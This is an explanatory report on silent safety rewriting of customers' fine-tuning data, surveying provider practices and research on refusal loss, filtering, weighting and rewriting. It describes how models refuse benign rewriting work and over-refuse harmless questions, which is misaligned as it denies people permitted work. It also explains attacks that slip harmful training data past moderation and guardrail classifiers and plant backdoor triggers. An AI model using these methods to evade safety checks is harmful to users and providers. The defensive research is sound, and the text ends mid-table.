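# Silent safety rewriting of customers' fine-tuning data: how it is done, what it costs and how to check it

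## Fine-tuning services and why a provider might change the data

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the responses the model should give. Several companies sell it as a service. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider, which holds the base model, does the training. A provider could add a safety rewriting step before training, in which another language model, the rewriter, alters some of the examples so that the finished model does not learn harmful behaviour from them. Researchers have proposed and tested this in papers. If a provider did it without telling the customer, the customer would end up with a model trained on text the customer never wrote or saw.

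### What the customer uploads and gets back

An online forum might fine-tune a model to label its comments. One training example might pair the prompt "Label this comment: 'Come near my sister again and I'll break your jaw'" with the response "threat". During training, software feeds the prompt to the model, measures the probability the model gives to "threat", and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise that probability. After enough examples, the model can label comments that weren't in the training data. Many services keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The most common method is LoRA.

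Fine-tuning datasets can be very small. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* suggests at least 100 to 500, while Amazon Web Services' *Supervised Fine-Tuning* advises customers to plan for thousands to tens of thousands per task. In a dataset of 50 examples, rewriting ten would change a fifth of what the customer was trying to teach the model.

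Customers usually get access to the fine-tuned model rather than a copy of it. OpenAI gives the customer an ID to use in requests, and Google gives the address of an endpoint. Amazon keeps the finished model on its own systems, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. But Together AI, which fine-tunes openly available models, will either host the result or let the customer download it. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers, notes that downloading lets other people reproduce the work, and that OpenAI's customers cannot download their tuned weights. To detect rewriting, a customer with an open base model can repeat the training on an untouched copy of the data and compare the two results, while a customer with only an endpoint has to work from the model's answers.

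### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training even when the customer's data contains nothing harmful. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, describes an early demonstration in which they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat on popular, benign datasets. After training on several of these datasets, the models answered significantly more harmful requests than before. Providers also have to plan for the customers who try to remove a model's safeguards on purpose.

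A much larger test followed in November 2026, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models, of 8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless data, as a provider might for an innocent customer. They used five datasets: Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which contain general instructions with helpful answers; GSM8K, which contains school maths problems; and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. Repeated runs, some of which trained all the weights instead of an adapter, produced 138 tuned models. The harmful-compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them.

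For example, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began to lay out a plan, but after the same amount of training on GSM8K, it still refused. Neither dataset contains anything to suggest that robbing banks is acceptable.

That Llama model complied with 0.7% of all the test requests before fine-tuning. After adapter training on the three instruction datasets it complied with 34% to 59%, and after full training on the same data with 54% to 84%. Ministral-8B started at 24% and reached 92% in its worst run. The maths and medical data raised compliance far less. Of 42 adapter runs on the seven main models, only three crossed the 10-point threshold, all with OLMo-2-13B trained on GSM8K. Runs that were identical except for the random seed differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a provider cannot predict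 the outcome from the dataset alone.

Narrow task data may still weaken a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper proposing a fine-tuning method that protects refusals, reports substantial safety losses after ordinary adapter training on GSM8K. One of its two models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept refusing after GSM8K training in the runs by Cao and colleagues. Differences in training settings or tests could explain the conflict, but that is a guess.

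Researchers only partly understand why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Cao and colleagues tested whether tuned models forget how to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on each original model and applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. At the last token (word fragment) of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 models, including those that complied with nearly everything. But at the last token before the answer begins, models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, against 87% in models that still refused.

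So the model keeps the information that a request is harmful, but something changes between reading the request and starting the answer. This result is a correlation, and the researchers do not claim causation. The probes were also less reliable on requests from sources they had not been fitted on. Other proposed explanations concern the data. One is that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, so a dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer may push the model towards answering everything. Other proposed causes are examples that resemble harmful ones, statistical outliers, and similarity between the customer's data and the data the developer used for safety training. All of these explanations could be partly true.

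The provider may therefore be hosting a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests because of data that no harmful-content filter would flag, and the customer has no obviously bad examples to delete. The gap between instruction data and task data suggests that the form of the examples matters as well as their subject, and a rewriter can change the form.

### Four ways to change or control a dataset

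A provider can also change the training method or test the finished model. It can screen, remove, add or rewrite examples in the data. The forum's training example shows how these four options differ.

Instead of rewriting the data, a provider can screen it, remove examples or add new ones. If it screens the data, software checks for harmful content and may reject the whole file because of the violent comment. If it removes examples, it deletes the comment and trains on the rest. If it adds examples, it leaves the comment unchanged and mixes in its own material, such as harmful requests followed by refusals.

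Rewriting keeps the example but changes its words. If the rewriter softens the comment to "Please stay away from my sister" and leaves the label unchanged, the model learns that a polite request is a threat. A meaning-preserving rewrite would avoid this, because it would not change the correct output for the customer's task. For a forum that needs to recognise threats, this requirement may rule out softening the comment at all.

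Rewriting is silent unless the provider tells the customer which examples it changed and how. It is still silent if the provider gives only a general notice that it "may modify training data", since the forum could not find out from that what had happened to its threat. Removals and additions can be silent in the same way.

### The market in late 2026

Fewer companies offer the simple version of this service than a year ago. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it did the same for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4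 and GPT-4.1 nano have already reached their shutdown date, 23 October 2026. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

Other providers have also scaled back their fine-tuning services. The French developer Mistral has deprecated its service and no longer actively supports it, according to its *Fine-tuning API (legacy)*. Its newer product for large companies, Forge, lets a company build models from its own data and run them on its own infrastructure, according to *Mistral Forge* (Niels, 2026). The data company Databricks scheduled its fine-tuning product for removal on 14 August 2026, and its *Prepare data for Foundation Model Fine-tuning (deprecated)* recommends training in a general computing environment instead.

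Many fine-tuning services remain. Microsoft (2026) was still adding features and training regions in April. Google Cloud offers tuning of its Gemini models on example responses, on pairs of better and worse responses, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring function rewards the good ones. Amazon fine-tunes models through its Bedrock service and, for its own Nova models, through Nova Forge. Together AI and Fireworks fine-tune open models.

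Some newer services leave more of the work to the customer. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, which offers "custom models you own", has customers write the training procedure themselves. With one option in Fireworks' *Secure Training*, the customer never uploads a dataset. The customer's own computer converts the text into tokens and sends them in batches, which Fireworks uses for the training step and does not keep as a dataset. A provider could in principle tamper with those batches too, but silent rewriting fits much more naturally into a managed service, where the customer hands over a file and waits for a model.

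### What providers document

Screening is the best documented of the four. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4o generation of models, describes how Microsoft checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training. If it finds too much, the job fails, and the customer gets a message that names the categories and asks them to fix the data. Microsoft then tests the finished model and blocks deployment if the harmful output exceeds its threshold. OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 safety categories and tells the customer which ones the model failed. It also rejects some uploads as unsafe. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer whose file was rejected this way insisted that the content was clean and complained of getting no clear explanation.

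Screening can stop legitimate work like the forum's. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after a job failed because of violent text. The organisation was building a classifier and needed those examples, so deleting them was "not a useful option". A provider might see rewriting the examples as a way to let the job run, but that could easily spoil the classifier.

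Google documents the removal of examples most clearly. Its API reports how many examples the service dropped, identifies some of them, and gives the reason for each one it identifies. The reasons Google Cloud lists are technical, such as too many tokens or an invalid image, and none concerns safety. But the format shows that a provider can account for changes example by example.

AWS's Nova Forge openly lets customers add Amazon's training data to their own and control the addition, partly to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. In one sample configuration, the customer's data makes up half the mix, and a "responsible AI" category makes up 1% of Amazon's half. AWS also mentions a "robust adaptation method" that limits changes to the base model's protections, but doesn't explain how it works.

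The closest thing to rewriting concerns format. AWS News' *Nova Forge SDK series part 2* (2026), a summary of an Amazon tutorial, describes a "data sanitization" step that removes strings such as "System:" because they clash with the markers Nova uses to structure a conversation. This alters the customer's text, but the purpose is to keep the training from breaking. Together AI describes a milder upload check, which looks for faulty encoding and malformed lines.

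The privacy commitments of AWS, Microsoft and Fireworks cover who can see a customer's data, what else the provider may use it for and how long it is kept. AWS states that Bedrock uses the data only for fine-tuning and does not store it after the job. Microsoft keeps uploaded data in the customer's own cloud resource, lets the customer delete it, and does not train foundation models on it without permission. Fireworks makes a similar promise about its own and shared models. On the pages that set out these commitments, neither Microsoft nor Fireworks promises to train on exactly the text the customer uploaded. Deleting data soon after training is good for privacy, but it could make rewriting harder to investigate because the altered version might be gone.

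None of these providers' documents describes rewriting a customer's examples for safety. The evidence for safety rewriting comes from research papers, and this report includes no documented case of a provider doing it to paying customers. That doesn't show that no provider does it, because a provider that rewrote data silently would be unlikely to document it, and most customers could look for signs of it only in the model's behaviour.

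## Choosing between rewriting and other safeguards

A provider that wants to keep a tuned model safe can reject the job, remove flagged examples, mix in safety examples, change the training algorithm, test the finished model or rewrite the data. It can also combine these methods, which differ in how they affect the customer's task, how much computing they need and how much the customer can see.

### Rejecting the job

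A classifier screens a file for harmful content in one pass, and rejecting the file saves the cost of training. The customer gets no model but knows something went wrong. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails this way.

Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers cannot change them. Ayala's organisation had approval to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the check on training data still stopped its fine-tuning job.

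Screening also misses disguised attacks. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) put questions from PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical reasoning, into a template that cast the model as an "absolutely obedient agent". OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.43% of the resulting examples. After training on them, GPT-3.5 complied with 56% of a set of harmful instructions, up from 0% before. Rejecting flagged data also cannot stop harmless data from weakening refusals.

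### Removing flagged examples

A provider can use the same kind of classifier to drop individual examples and train on the rest. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated an ordinary customer who uploads maths problems from GSM8K without noticing that 5% of the file is harmful. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and had GPT-4o judge its answers to harmful requests from the AdvBench test set.

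The original model gave unsafe answers to 10% of the requests. This rose to 96% after training on the untouched file, and to 45% after training on the file with the flagged examples removed. Removing them did not reduce maths accuracy, which was 33.0% with the untouched file and 34.7% with removal.

The benefit of removing harmful examples depends heavily on the classifier. When all the training data was harmful, Granite Guardian missed 3% of the examples, and the model trained after removal gave unsafe answers to 21% of the requests. With Llama Guard, which missed 18%, the model gave unsafe answers to 44%. The researchers then added two sentences to every harmful response, claiming that it contained nothing harmful. This caused Granite Guardian to miss 34% of the examples, and the trained model gave unsafe answers to 85% of the requests.

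The maths result doesn't apply to a customer like the forum that wants to label threats, because the harmful examples in that experiment had nothing to do with maths. The forum's violent comments teach the model when to use the "threat" label, and a model trained without them might rarely use it. The forum would know why its classifier was missing threats only if the provider reported what it removed, as Google does for technical faults.

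### Mixing in safety examples

Mixing safety examples into the data trains the model to refuse harmful requests while it learns the task. Peng and colleagues tested this on a mix of nine parts maths, one part harmful data and one part safety examples. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.5% of the AdvBench requests and solved 35.0% of the maths problems. When they also removed flagged examples, the figures were 5.8% and 35.6%. Combining these two simple methods therefore worked well, at least where the harmful data was irrelevant to the task.

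Safety examples can fail if they look too different from the customer's data. A model might learn to refuse a request in an ordinary chat format but still comply when the same request comes in the customer's template. In 2024 Eiras and colleagues proposed using another language model to paraphrase the safety examples to match the format and style of the customer's data, so the provider rewrites its own text rather than the customer's.

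They tested it on GPT-3.5 with the obedient-agent data. Mixing in ordinary safety examples at a rate of 10% cut compliance with harmful instructions from 56% to 24%, and paraphrased ones cut it to 0%. Accuracy on PIQA stayed between 84% and 85% throughout. With normal PIQA data, the kind an honest customer would upload, accuracy was 87% without safety examples and 89% with the paraphrased ones.

Task results were worse in another attack, in which a language model reworded the PIQA questions as instructions. Adding paraphrased safety examples to this training data lowered accuracy from 76% to 69%, and adding ordinary ones lowered it to 21%.

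Very few paraphrased examples may be enough. When they made up 1% of the training mix, Llama-2 7B's compliance with harmful requests usually stayed below 5%. But these models tended to refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How do I shoot a photo?", than models trained with other safety mixes. They still refused fewer than the original model, which refused 78% of such questions.

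The provider may have to paraphrase its whole safety dataset for every job, and an attacker could design training examples to make the paraphraser produce harmful answers. The customer can't find the additions by looking at the uploaded file, so they are silent unless the provider reports them or, as AWS does with Nova Forge, lets customers set the mix.

### Changing the training algorithm

A provider can also train on the customer's exact text but control how much the model learns from each part of it. The main method that Peng and colleagues propose does this within a single response. A guardrail model, which is a classifier that judges whether text is safe, reads the response in pieces of about five words. After each piece it gives a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how safe the response is so far. Training then minimises this quantity for each token in the piece:

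*s* × (error in predicting the customer's text) + (1 − *s*) × λ × (difference from the original model's predictions)

λ sets the strength of the second term. In a safe passage, the score *s* is close to 1, and the model learns the customer's text as usual. In a harmful passage, *s* is close to 0, and training keeps the model near its original behaviour. If a response refuses, then gives harmful instructions, then refuses again, *s* is high, then low, then high.

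In the test with 5% harmful data, this weighting brought unsafe answers down to 5%, compared with 45% with removal. Maths accuracy was 36.4%, slightly higher than with removal. Scoring 100 maths examples took about 15 seconds on eight A40 graphics processors, so 10,000 would take about 25 minutes.

The paper also derives a limit on how harmful the tuned model can become:

Harm(tuned) ≤ Harm(original) + √(2ε) + δ

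Here ε measures how far the tuned model's predictions have moved from the original's, and δ is the guardrail's worst-case miss rate. The limit is useful only if both are small. Once ε reaches 0.5, the square root equals 1, which is already the maximum possible harm. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

Some other changes to training reduce the quality of the customer's model far more. An earlier method, Deep Token, limits what the model learns from the first five tokens of every response. In the same test, it cut maths accuracy to 12.4% and did not improve safety. The researchers suspect that its settings need careful tuning for each model.

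Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, avoid the separate guardrail model. Before any customer arrives, the provider trains its base model so that small changes to the weights barely reduce its error on harmful examples. Such examples then exert only a weak pull at the start of later training. During the customer's job, the method gives each example a score:

*r* = log (probability of the customer's response ÷ probability of a standard refusal)

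Within each batch, the method gives more influence to examples with higher scores. If the model is much more likely to refuse than to give the customer's response, it learns little from that example. The method recalculates the scores throughout training.

With Llama-2-7B and data that was 20% harmful, Antibody reduced the average share of harmful answers across four tasks from 33.6% to 7.0%. Average task performance rose from 62.6% to 63.5%. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended instructions, a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer 58.1% of the time, down from 61.4%, and 24% of the answers to harmful requests were still harmful.

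An experiment on maths data tested Antibody's parts by adding them one at a time. Basic preparation of the base model raised accuracy from 10.9% to 16.0%. Weighting the examples then lowered accuracy to 13.8% but cut harmful answers from 13.0% to 4.4%. Further preparation, which trains the model to keep refusing even after harmful updates, raised accuracy to 15.1% and cut harmful answers to 1.2%. The weighting therefore reduced how much the model learned from the customer's data, but the two preparation steps more than made up for the loss. On maths data with no harmful examples, Antibody also reached higher accuracy than ordinary training, at 15.8% against 12.2%.

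Antibody lengthened each fine-tuning job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours on one graphics processor. The preparation took 5.8 hours instead of 1.0, but a provider needs to do it only once per base model.

Either method can be as silent as rewriting. The customer's file stays intact while parts of it count for less in training, and nothing in the finished model identifies those parts. Both methods could also harm the forum. If a guardrail scores its violent comments as unsafe, or the base model is more likely to refuse than to label them, the fine-tuned model will learn less from the examples the forum needs. Neither paper tested a task like this.

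### Testing the finished model

A test after training can detect when harmless data has weakened the model's refusals. Microsoft tests the tuned model by simulating conversations with it. The test doesn't affect how well the model performs the customer's task, but the provider has to finish training before it finds out that the model is unusable. Microsoft doesn't charge the customer for training a model that fails the test.

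The customer learns which categories of harm the model failed on, but not which examples caused it to fail. Microsoft tells the customer to review the data and resubmit, which isn't much help if the data is harmless. A retrained model might even pass by luck, given how much results varied in tests by Cao and colleagues between runs that differed only in their random seeds.

### The case for rewriting

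Rewriting can let a provider accept a job it would otherwise reject, and keep useful parts of examples it would otherwise delete. Suppose a heating company uploads its support chats, and in one of them a technician correctly diagnoses a boiler fault, then explains how to bypass the gas safety valve. Rejecting the job would lose the whole dataset, and deleting the chat would lose the diagnosis. A rewriter could keep the diagnosis and replace the dangerous step with advice to call an engineer.

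Weighting could also keep the diagnosis, but it can only hold the model near its original behaviour on the dangerous step, whereas a rewrite trains it on a better answer. Rewriting may also help when no single example is harmful but the form of the whole dataset weakens refusals. Researchers have tested several methods that rewrite responses and others that only add instructions to the prompts.

Rewriting usually takes more computing than screening because the rewriter has to generate new text, which the provider should then check. It should have to outperform weighting as well as deletion, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues compared rewriting with weighting.

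Exempting the data from rewriting and then testing the finished model would work better for a classifier like Ayala's, which needs violent text as input. Rewriting makes most sense when the harmful content is in the response and the customer's task doesn't depend on that content.

An advantage of rejection is that the customer notices it and can object, change the data or go to another provider. After a silent rewrite the job appears to succeed, so a forum could deploy a poor threat classifier with no reason to suspect that anyone had changed its data. Telling customers about the rewriting would remove much of this advantage.

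But rejection can be opaque too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data analysis into plans, and the tuned model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had produced a passing model, using the same random seed and settings, and this time the model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying, but didn't explain the cause.

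The fault may have been in the testing system. In another thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several customers reported that the safety tests had stopped with errors, and they got the same reply. Checks on uploaded files have caused similar confusion. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, OpenAI's public moderation tool approved almost all of a customer's dataset, but the fine-tuning service rejected the file as unsafe. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* complained that a dataset could be blocked a month after it was prepared.

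These are customers' own accounts and don't show how often such failures happen, but they weaken the claim that rejection is transparent. Still, the customer with the older dataset could see that two identical jobs had ended differently and ask why. If OpenAI had silently rewritten the data the second time, both jobs might have passed. Providers have good reason to explain rejections better, but unexplained rejections are a poor justification for changing data in secret.

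No study has compared all these options on the same data, so the choices in this table are partly a matter of judgement.

| What the provider finds | Reasonable first choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the file teaches harmful behaviour | Reject the job and explain why | An honest customer may be turned away by mistake |
| A few harmful examples unrelated to the task | Remove them and list them for the customer | The classifier will miss some |
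| Harmful text that the task needs as input | Agree an exemption, keep the text and test the model | Someone has to review the customer's purpose |
| Useful responses with harmful passages | Weight those passages down, or rewrite them and show the customer | Weighting teaches no better answer, and a rewrite may change the meaning |
| Nothing harmful, but similar data has weakened refusals before | Mix in safety examples that resemble the customer's data | The model may refuse more harmless questions |
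| A finished model that fails the safety test | Retrain with safety examples or weighting, then test again | The provider pays for a second training run |

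## How training responses are rewritten

A provider that rewrites responses has to choose which examples to change, instruct the rewriter, generate new text and check it. It also needs a log of its changes and a rule for rewrites that fail the check. Most published methods cover only some of these steps, and several come from work on cleaning up toxic text or correcting weak answers, where there is no paying customer to consider.

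The heating company's support chat is a borderline case. A customer writes that the boiler lights but cuts out after a few seconds. The technician replies that the flame sensor is probably dirty and explains how to check, then describes how to bypass the gas safety valve so that the house has heat overnight. That last step could kill someone if the model gives it to householders, but a similar step might be part of a legitimate test procedure if the company is training the model for its own qualified engineers.

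### Selecting examples and instructing the rewriter

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) rewrite every example instead of choosing which ones to rewrite. No harmful example is skipped, but rewriting can introduce errors into any harmless chat.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores. They rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 and turned those that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. The pages were for pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge collection of text. On such a scale, the boiler chat might score 0 because most of it is ordinary advice, or 4 because of the valve.

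A text classifier won't find harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals, so a provider could look at each example's effect on the model. *GradShield* (2026) estimates how much training on a given example would change the model's safety. *DataShield* (2026) measures how strongly each example pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with compliance. Both methods remove the examples they find, but a provider could rewrite them instead.

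Rewriting can badly damage training data if the rewriter's instructions leave out the customer's task. Maini and colleagues told their rewriter to explain why content is sensitive and to make every sentence safe when read alone. The rewriter turned the caption of a 1920 lynching postcard into a conversation about racism between a parent and a child. That may be good pretraining data, but it would teach a museum's caption-writing model to write dialogues instead.

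For the boiler chat, the provider could instruct the rewriter to replace any step that bypasses a safety device with advice to turn the boiler off and call a gas engineer, and to keep everything else word for word. To write good instructions, the provider needs to know whether householders or engineers will use the model. The obvious way to find out is to ask the company, but a provider that rewrites silently would probably avoid asking.

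### Generating the new text

Models sometimes refuse to rewrite text. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, asked GPT-4o mini to rephrase 11,905 hateful social media posts without the hate. It refused 4,103 of them, and retrying with a more detailed prompt recovered only 474. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested nine models on three English datasets and found refusal rates from about 3% to 32%, counting answers that added unnecessary moral advice as refusals.

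Posts that mentioned nationality were overrepresented among the refusals by a factor of 1.63, and posts about religion by a factor of 1.49. If the forum's provider dropped every comment that its rewriter refused, the threat classifier would lose more examples of threats against some groups than others. If nobody checked for refusals, the boiler model could be trained to answer a question about a flame sensor with "Sorry, I can't help with that."

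Im and colleagues cut one refusal rate from 11.8% to 1.1% by translating the text into Chinese, rewriting it and translating it back. Halloran and Bhatt use a rewriter whose refusals have already been removed. This is simpler, but it means using a model with weaker safeguards in the safety step.

A provider can also generate several rewrites and pick the best. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, sampled 18 versions of each toxic text, three at each of six temperatures (settings for how random the output is). They scored each version with

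score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

and set λ to 0.5. They also held down words that a small model trained on toxic text was especially likely to produce. After training on the result, GPT2-XL's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 0.54 to 0.18. The variety of two-word sequences in its output also fell by about half.

With equal weights on toxicity and meaning, a large drop in toxicity can make up for a change in meaning. One published rewrite turned a complaint about foreigners into "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on."

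### Checking, falling back and logging

Yuan and colleagues had the model that rewrote each text also check whether the new version kept the meaning and whether it was still toxic. They planned to discard any version that failed. But their final dataset has 8,276 texts, exactly the number that the model did not refuse to rewrite, so the checks seem to have removed nothing. *SHARD* (2026) is stricter and drops every rewritten response that a judge model does not rate as more helpful than the original.

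A provider's staff could also read a few rewrites before training starts. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) requires the AI agent that prepares the data to read 5 to 10 rewritten examples at this stage. This check would quickly reveal a rewriter that puts a disclaimer on every answer, but it is much less likely to catch rare errors. If 2% of the rewrites are wrong, a sample of ten has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

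When a rewrite fails, the provider can keep the original or drop the example. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses the rewrite if it passes a check on the task and the original if it doesn't. *Mind the Gap* (2025) first tries to get a correct answer from the model being trained, then a correct paraphrase of the expert's answer, and uses the expert's original answer if both fail. Both methods rewrite good answers into the model's own style, so the original is always acceptable.

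Falling back to the original response can return harmful content to the training data. If the rewrite omits the diagnosis and the provider restores the technician's reply, the model learns how to bypass the valve. It would be more sensible to fall back only when the original is harmless, and otherwise to drop the example or ask the customer about it.

The log should let someone reconstruct each change. *Data-Juicer 2.0* (2025), a data-processing system, records statistics such as text length after every operation and reports large shifts. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* adds a column that describes which examples each rewrite targeted and how it changed them. For the boiler chat, a useful entry would hold the original and rewritten replies, the reason for selecting the original, the instructions, which version of the rewriter was used and the results of the checks. A provider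 that promises to delete customer data soon after training would have to decide how long to keep these entries.

### CTRL: revising responses to lower their perplexity

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, took a less direct approach. Their method, CTRL, revises harmless responses and leaves the harmful ones alone. It relies on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

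perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

The researchers found that a safety-trained Llama-3-8B had lower perplexity on safe responses to dangerous requests than on harmful responses or general text. They reasoned that training on more low-perplexity text would reinforce the model's existing preferences, including its preference for refusing, even if the text had nothing to do with safety.

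CTRL lowers perplexity with a beam search, which keeps a few of the best candidates at each round and builds on them:

1. Give a language model the prompt and response, and ask for a revision that presents "an alternative perspective in answering the query".
2. Repeat this with 25 combinations of two settings for randomness. The researchers tried all 25 because no setting reliably gave lower perplexity.
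3. Discard revisions that fail the quality limits, and keep the three with the lowest perplexity.
4. Revise each of those three in the same way, and stop after five rounds.

Under this recipe, the model revises a single example 25 times in the first round and 75 times in each of the next four, for a total of 325 revisions. This is practical only because CTRL revises a small part of the dataset.

CTRL sets quality limits for readability and helpfulness. The readability score compares the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech with those in more than 50,000 ordinary sentences. For helpfulness, a language model rates relevance, clarity, comprehensiveness and usefulness from 0 to 5, and CTRL averages the ratings. The limits are very loose. According to a footnote, CTRL rejects a revision only if a score falls below 10% of the original's, so a response rated 4 for helpfulness could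 drop to 0.4 and still pass. On 100 sample texts, the average scores stayed about the same or improved. But neither score measures whether the revision gives the same answer as the original. In the forum's case, a revision that offers an "alternative perspective" on a threat could say that it isn't a threat.

CTRL adds the revisions to the dataset and keeps all the original examples, including harmful ones. In one test, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, and it complied with 81.5% of AdvBench requests. When they added an equal amount of revised text, compliance fell to 23.5%. With 10,000 examples, it fell from 74.2% to 13.7%. The paper calls this pre-training, but the models were already trained, so the test is closer to a fine-tuning job.

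CTRL also gave Llama-3-8B some protection when used before an attack. After training on data that included revised text and then fine-tuning on 50 harmful examples, the model complied with 43.1% of harmful requests, compared with 95.2% without CTRL. Larger amounts of harmful data overwhelmed the protection.

These are large effects, but the main experiments don't include models trained with the same amount of extra, unrevised text, so they don't show how much the lower perplexity contributed. A smaller experiment used safety examples instead of general text. In the 2,000-example test, unrevised safety examples brought Llama-3-8B down to 20.9%, slightly better than CTRL with general text, and revised ones to 9.6%. A provider that already has safety examples could therefore get most of the benefit without the beam search.

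### Open-book benign rewriting

Halloran and Bhatt's method shows the rewriter harmless texts that resemble the example it is rewriting. For each example *x*, it works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns *x* into a list of numbers, φ(*x*), that represents its meaning.
2. A search finds the three texts *b* in a harmless collection with the highest cosine similarity to *x*, which is φ(*x*)·φ(*b*) ÷ (‖φ(*x*)‖ ‖φ(*b*)‖).
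3. The rewriter receives a fixed instruction *s*, the three harmless texts and *x*.
4. The rewriter's output replaces *x* in the dataset.

The provider then fine-tunes on the new dataset in the usual way. The closed-book version gives the rewriter nearly the same instruction but no harmless texts. Neither version checks the output or falls back to the original.

The instruction states that an attacker has altered the text, forbids refusals and requires terse output. In the main experiments, output was limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. These choices suit text from an attacker, but they could easily shorten an honest technician's careful list of checks. The instruction calls the text a "query", while the algorithm refers to training samples, so it is unclear whether the rewriter changes prompts, responses or both.

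Halloran and Bhatt offer a proof that harmless texts make a harmless rewrite more likely. It treats the rewriter as if it judged whether the material was benign (B) or malicious (M) and then wrote accordingly. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a benign judgement:

P(B | *s*, *b*, *x*) ÷ P(M | *s*, *b*, *x*) = [P(*b* | B) ÷ P(*b* | M)] × [P(B | *s*, *x*) ÷ P(M | *s*, *x*)]

Suppose the odds are even without the harmless texts, and those texts are three times as likely under B as under M. Adding them makes the odds three to one in favour of B, which raises the probability of a benign judgement from 50% to 75%.

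The proof needs several assumptions:

- The harmless texts must be more likely under B than under M. The paper infers this from the fact that they come from a harmless collection, but a real rewriter may not treat them as evidence in this way.
- The harmless texts must affect the output only through the judgement.
- The harmless texts must be independent of *x* once the judgement is known, although the algorithm picks them because they resemble *x*.
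- A benign judgement must make harmless output strictly more likely. The paper assumes only that it is at least as likely, which is too weak for the strict improvement in the theorem.

Even if all of these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or guarantee that the rewrite keeps the meaning. For example, a rewriter that replaced every example with the same polite phrase would always produce harmless text but lose the original meaning.

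### Safety results and cost

Most of the experiments concern backdoors. An attacker puts a trigger phrase such as "Current year: 2024" in harmful training examples, so that the model misbehaves when the phrase appears. Halloran and Bhatt tested four models against five such attacks, each with 400 poisoned and 400 harmless examples. For requests containing the trigger, they counted every answer that wasn't a refusal.

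Without a defence, the average harmful-compliance rate was 74.6%. Open-book rewriting reduced it to 30.7% and closed-book rewriting to 40.2%. A simple instruction to paraphrase the text reduced it to 41.0%, so most of the benefit came from rewording of any kind, perhaps because it breaks up the trigger phrases. The best defence without rewriting, which filters the model's output as it answers, reduced the rate to 49.0%.

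Harmful examples without a trigger were harder to neutralise. The researchers mixed 2% harmful examples into a dataset of 5,000 and tested the trained models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. These are the harmful-compliance rates:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No rewriting | Closed-book rewriting | Open-book rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
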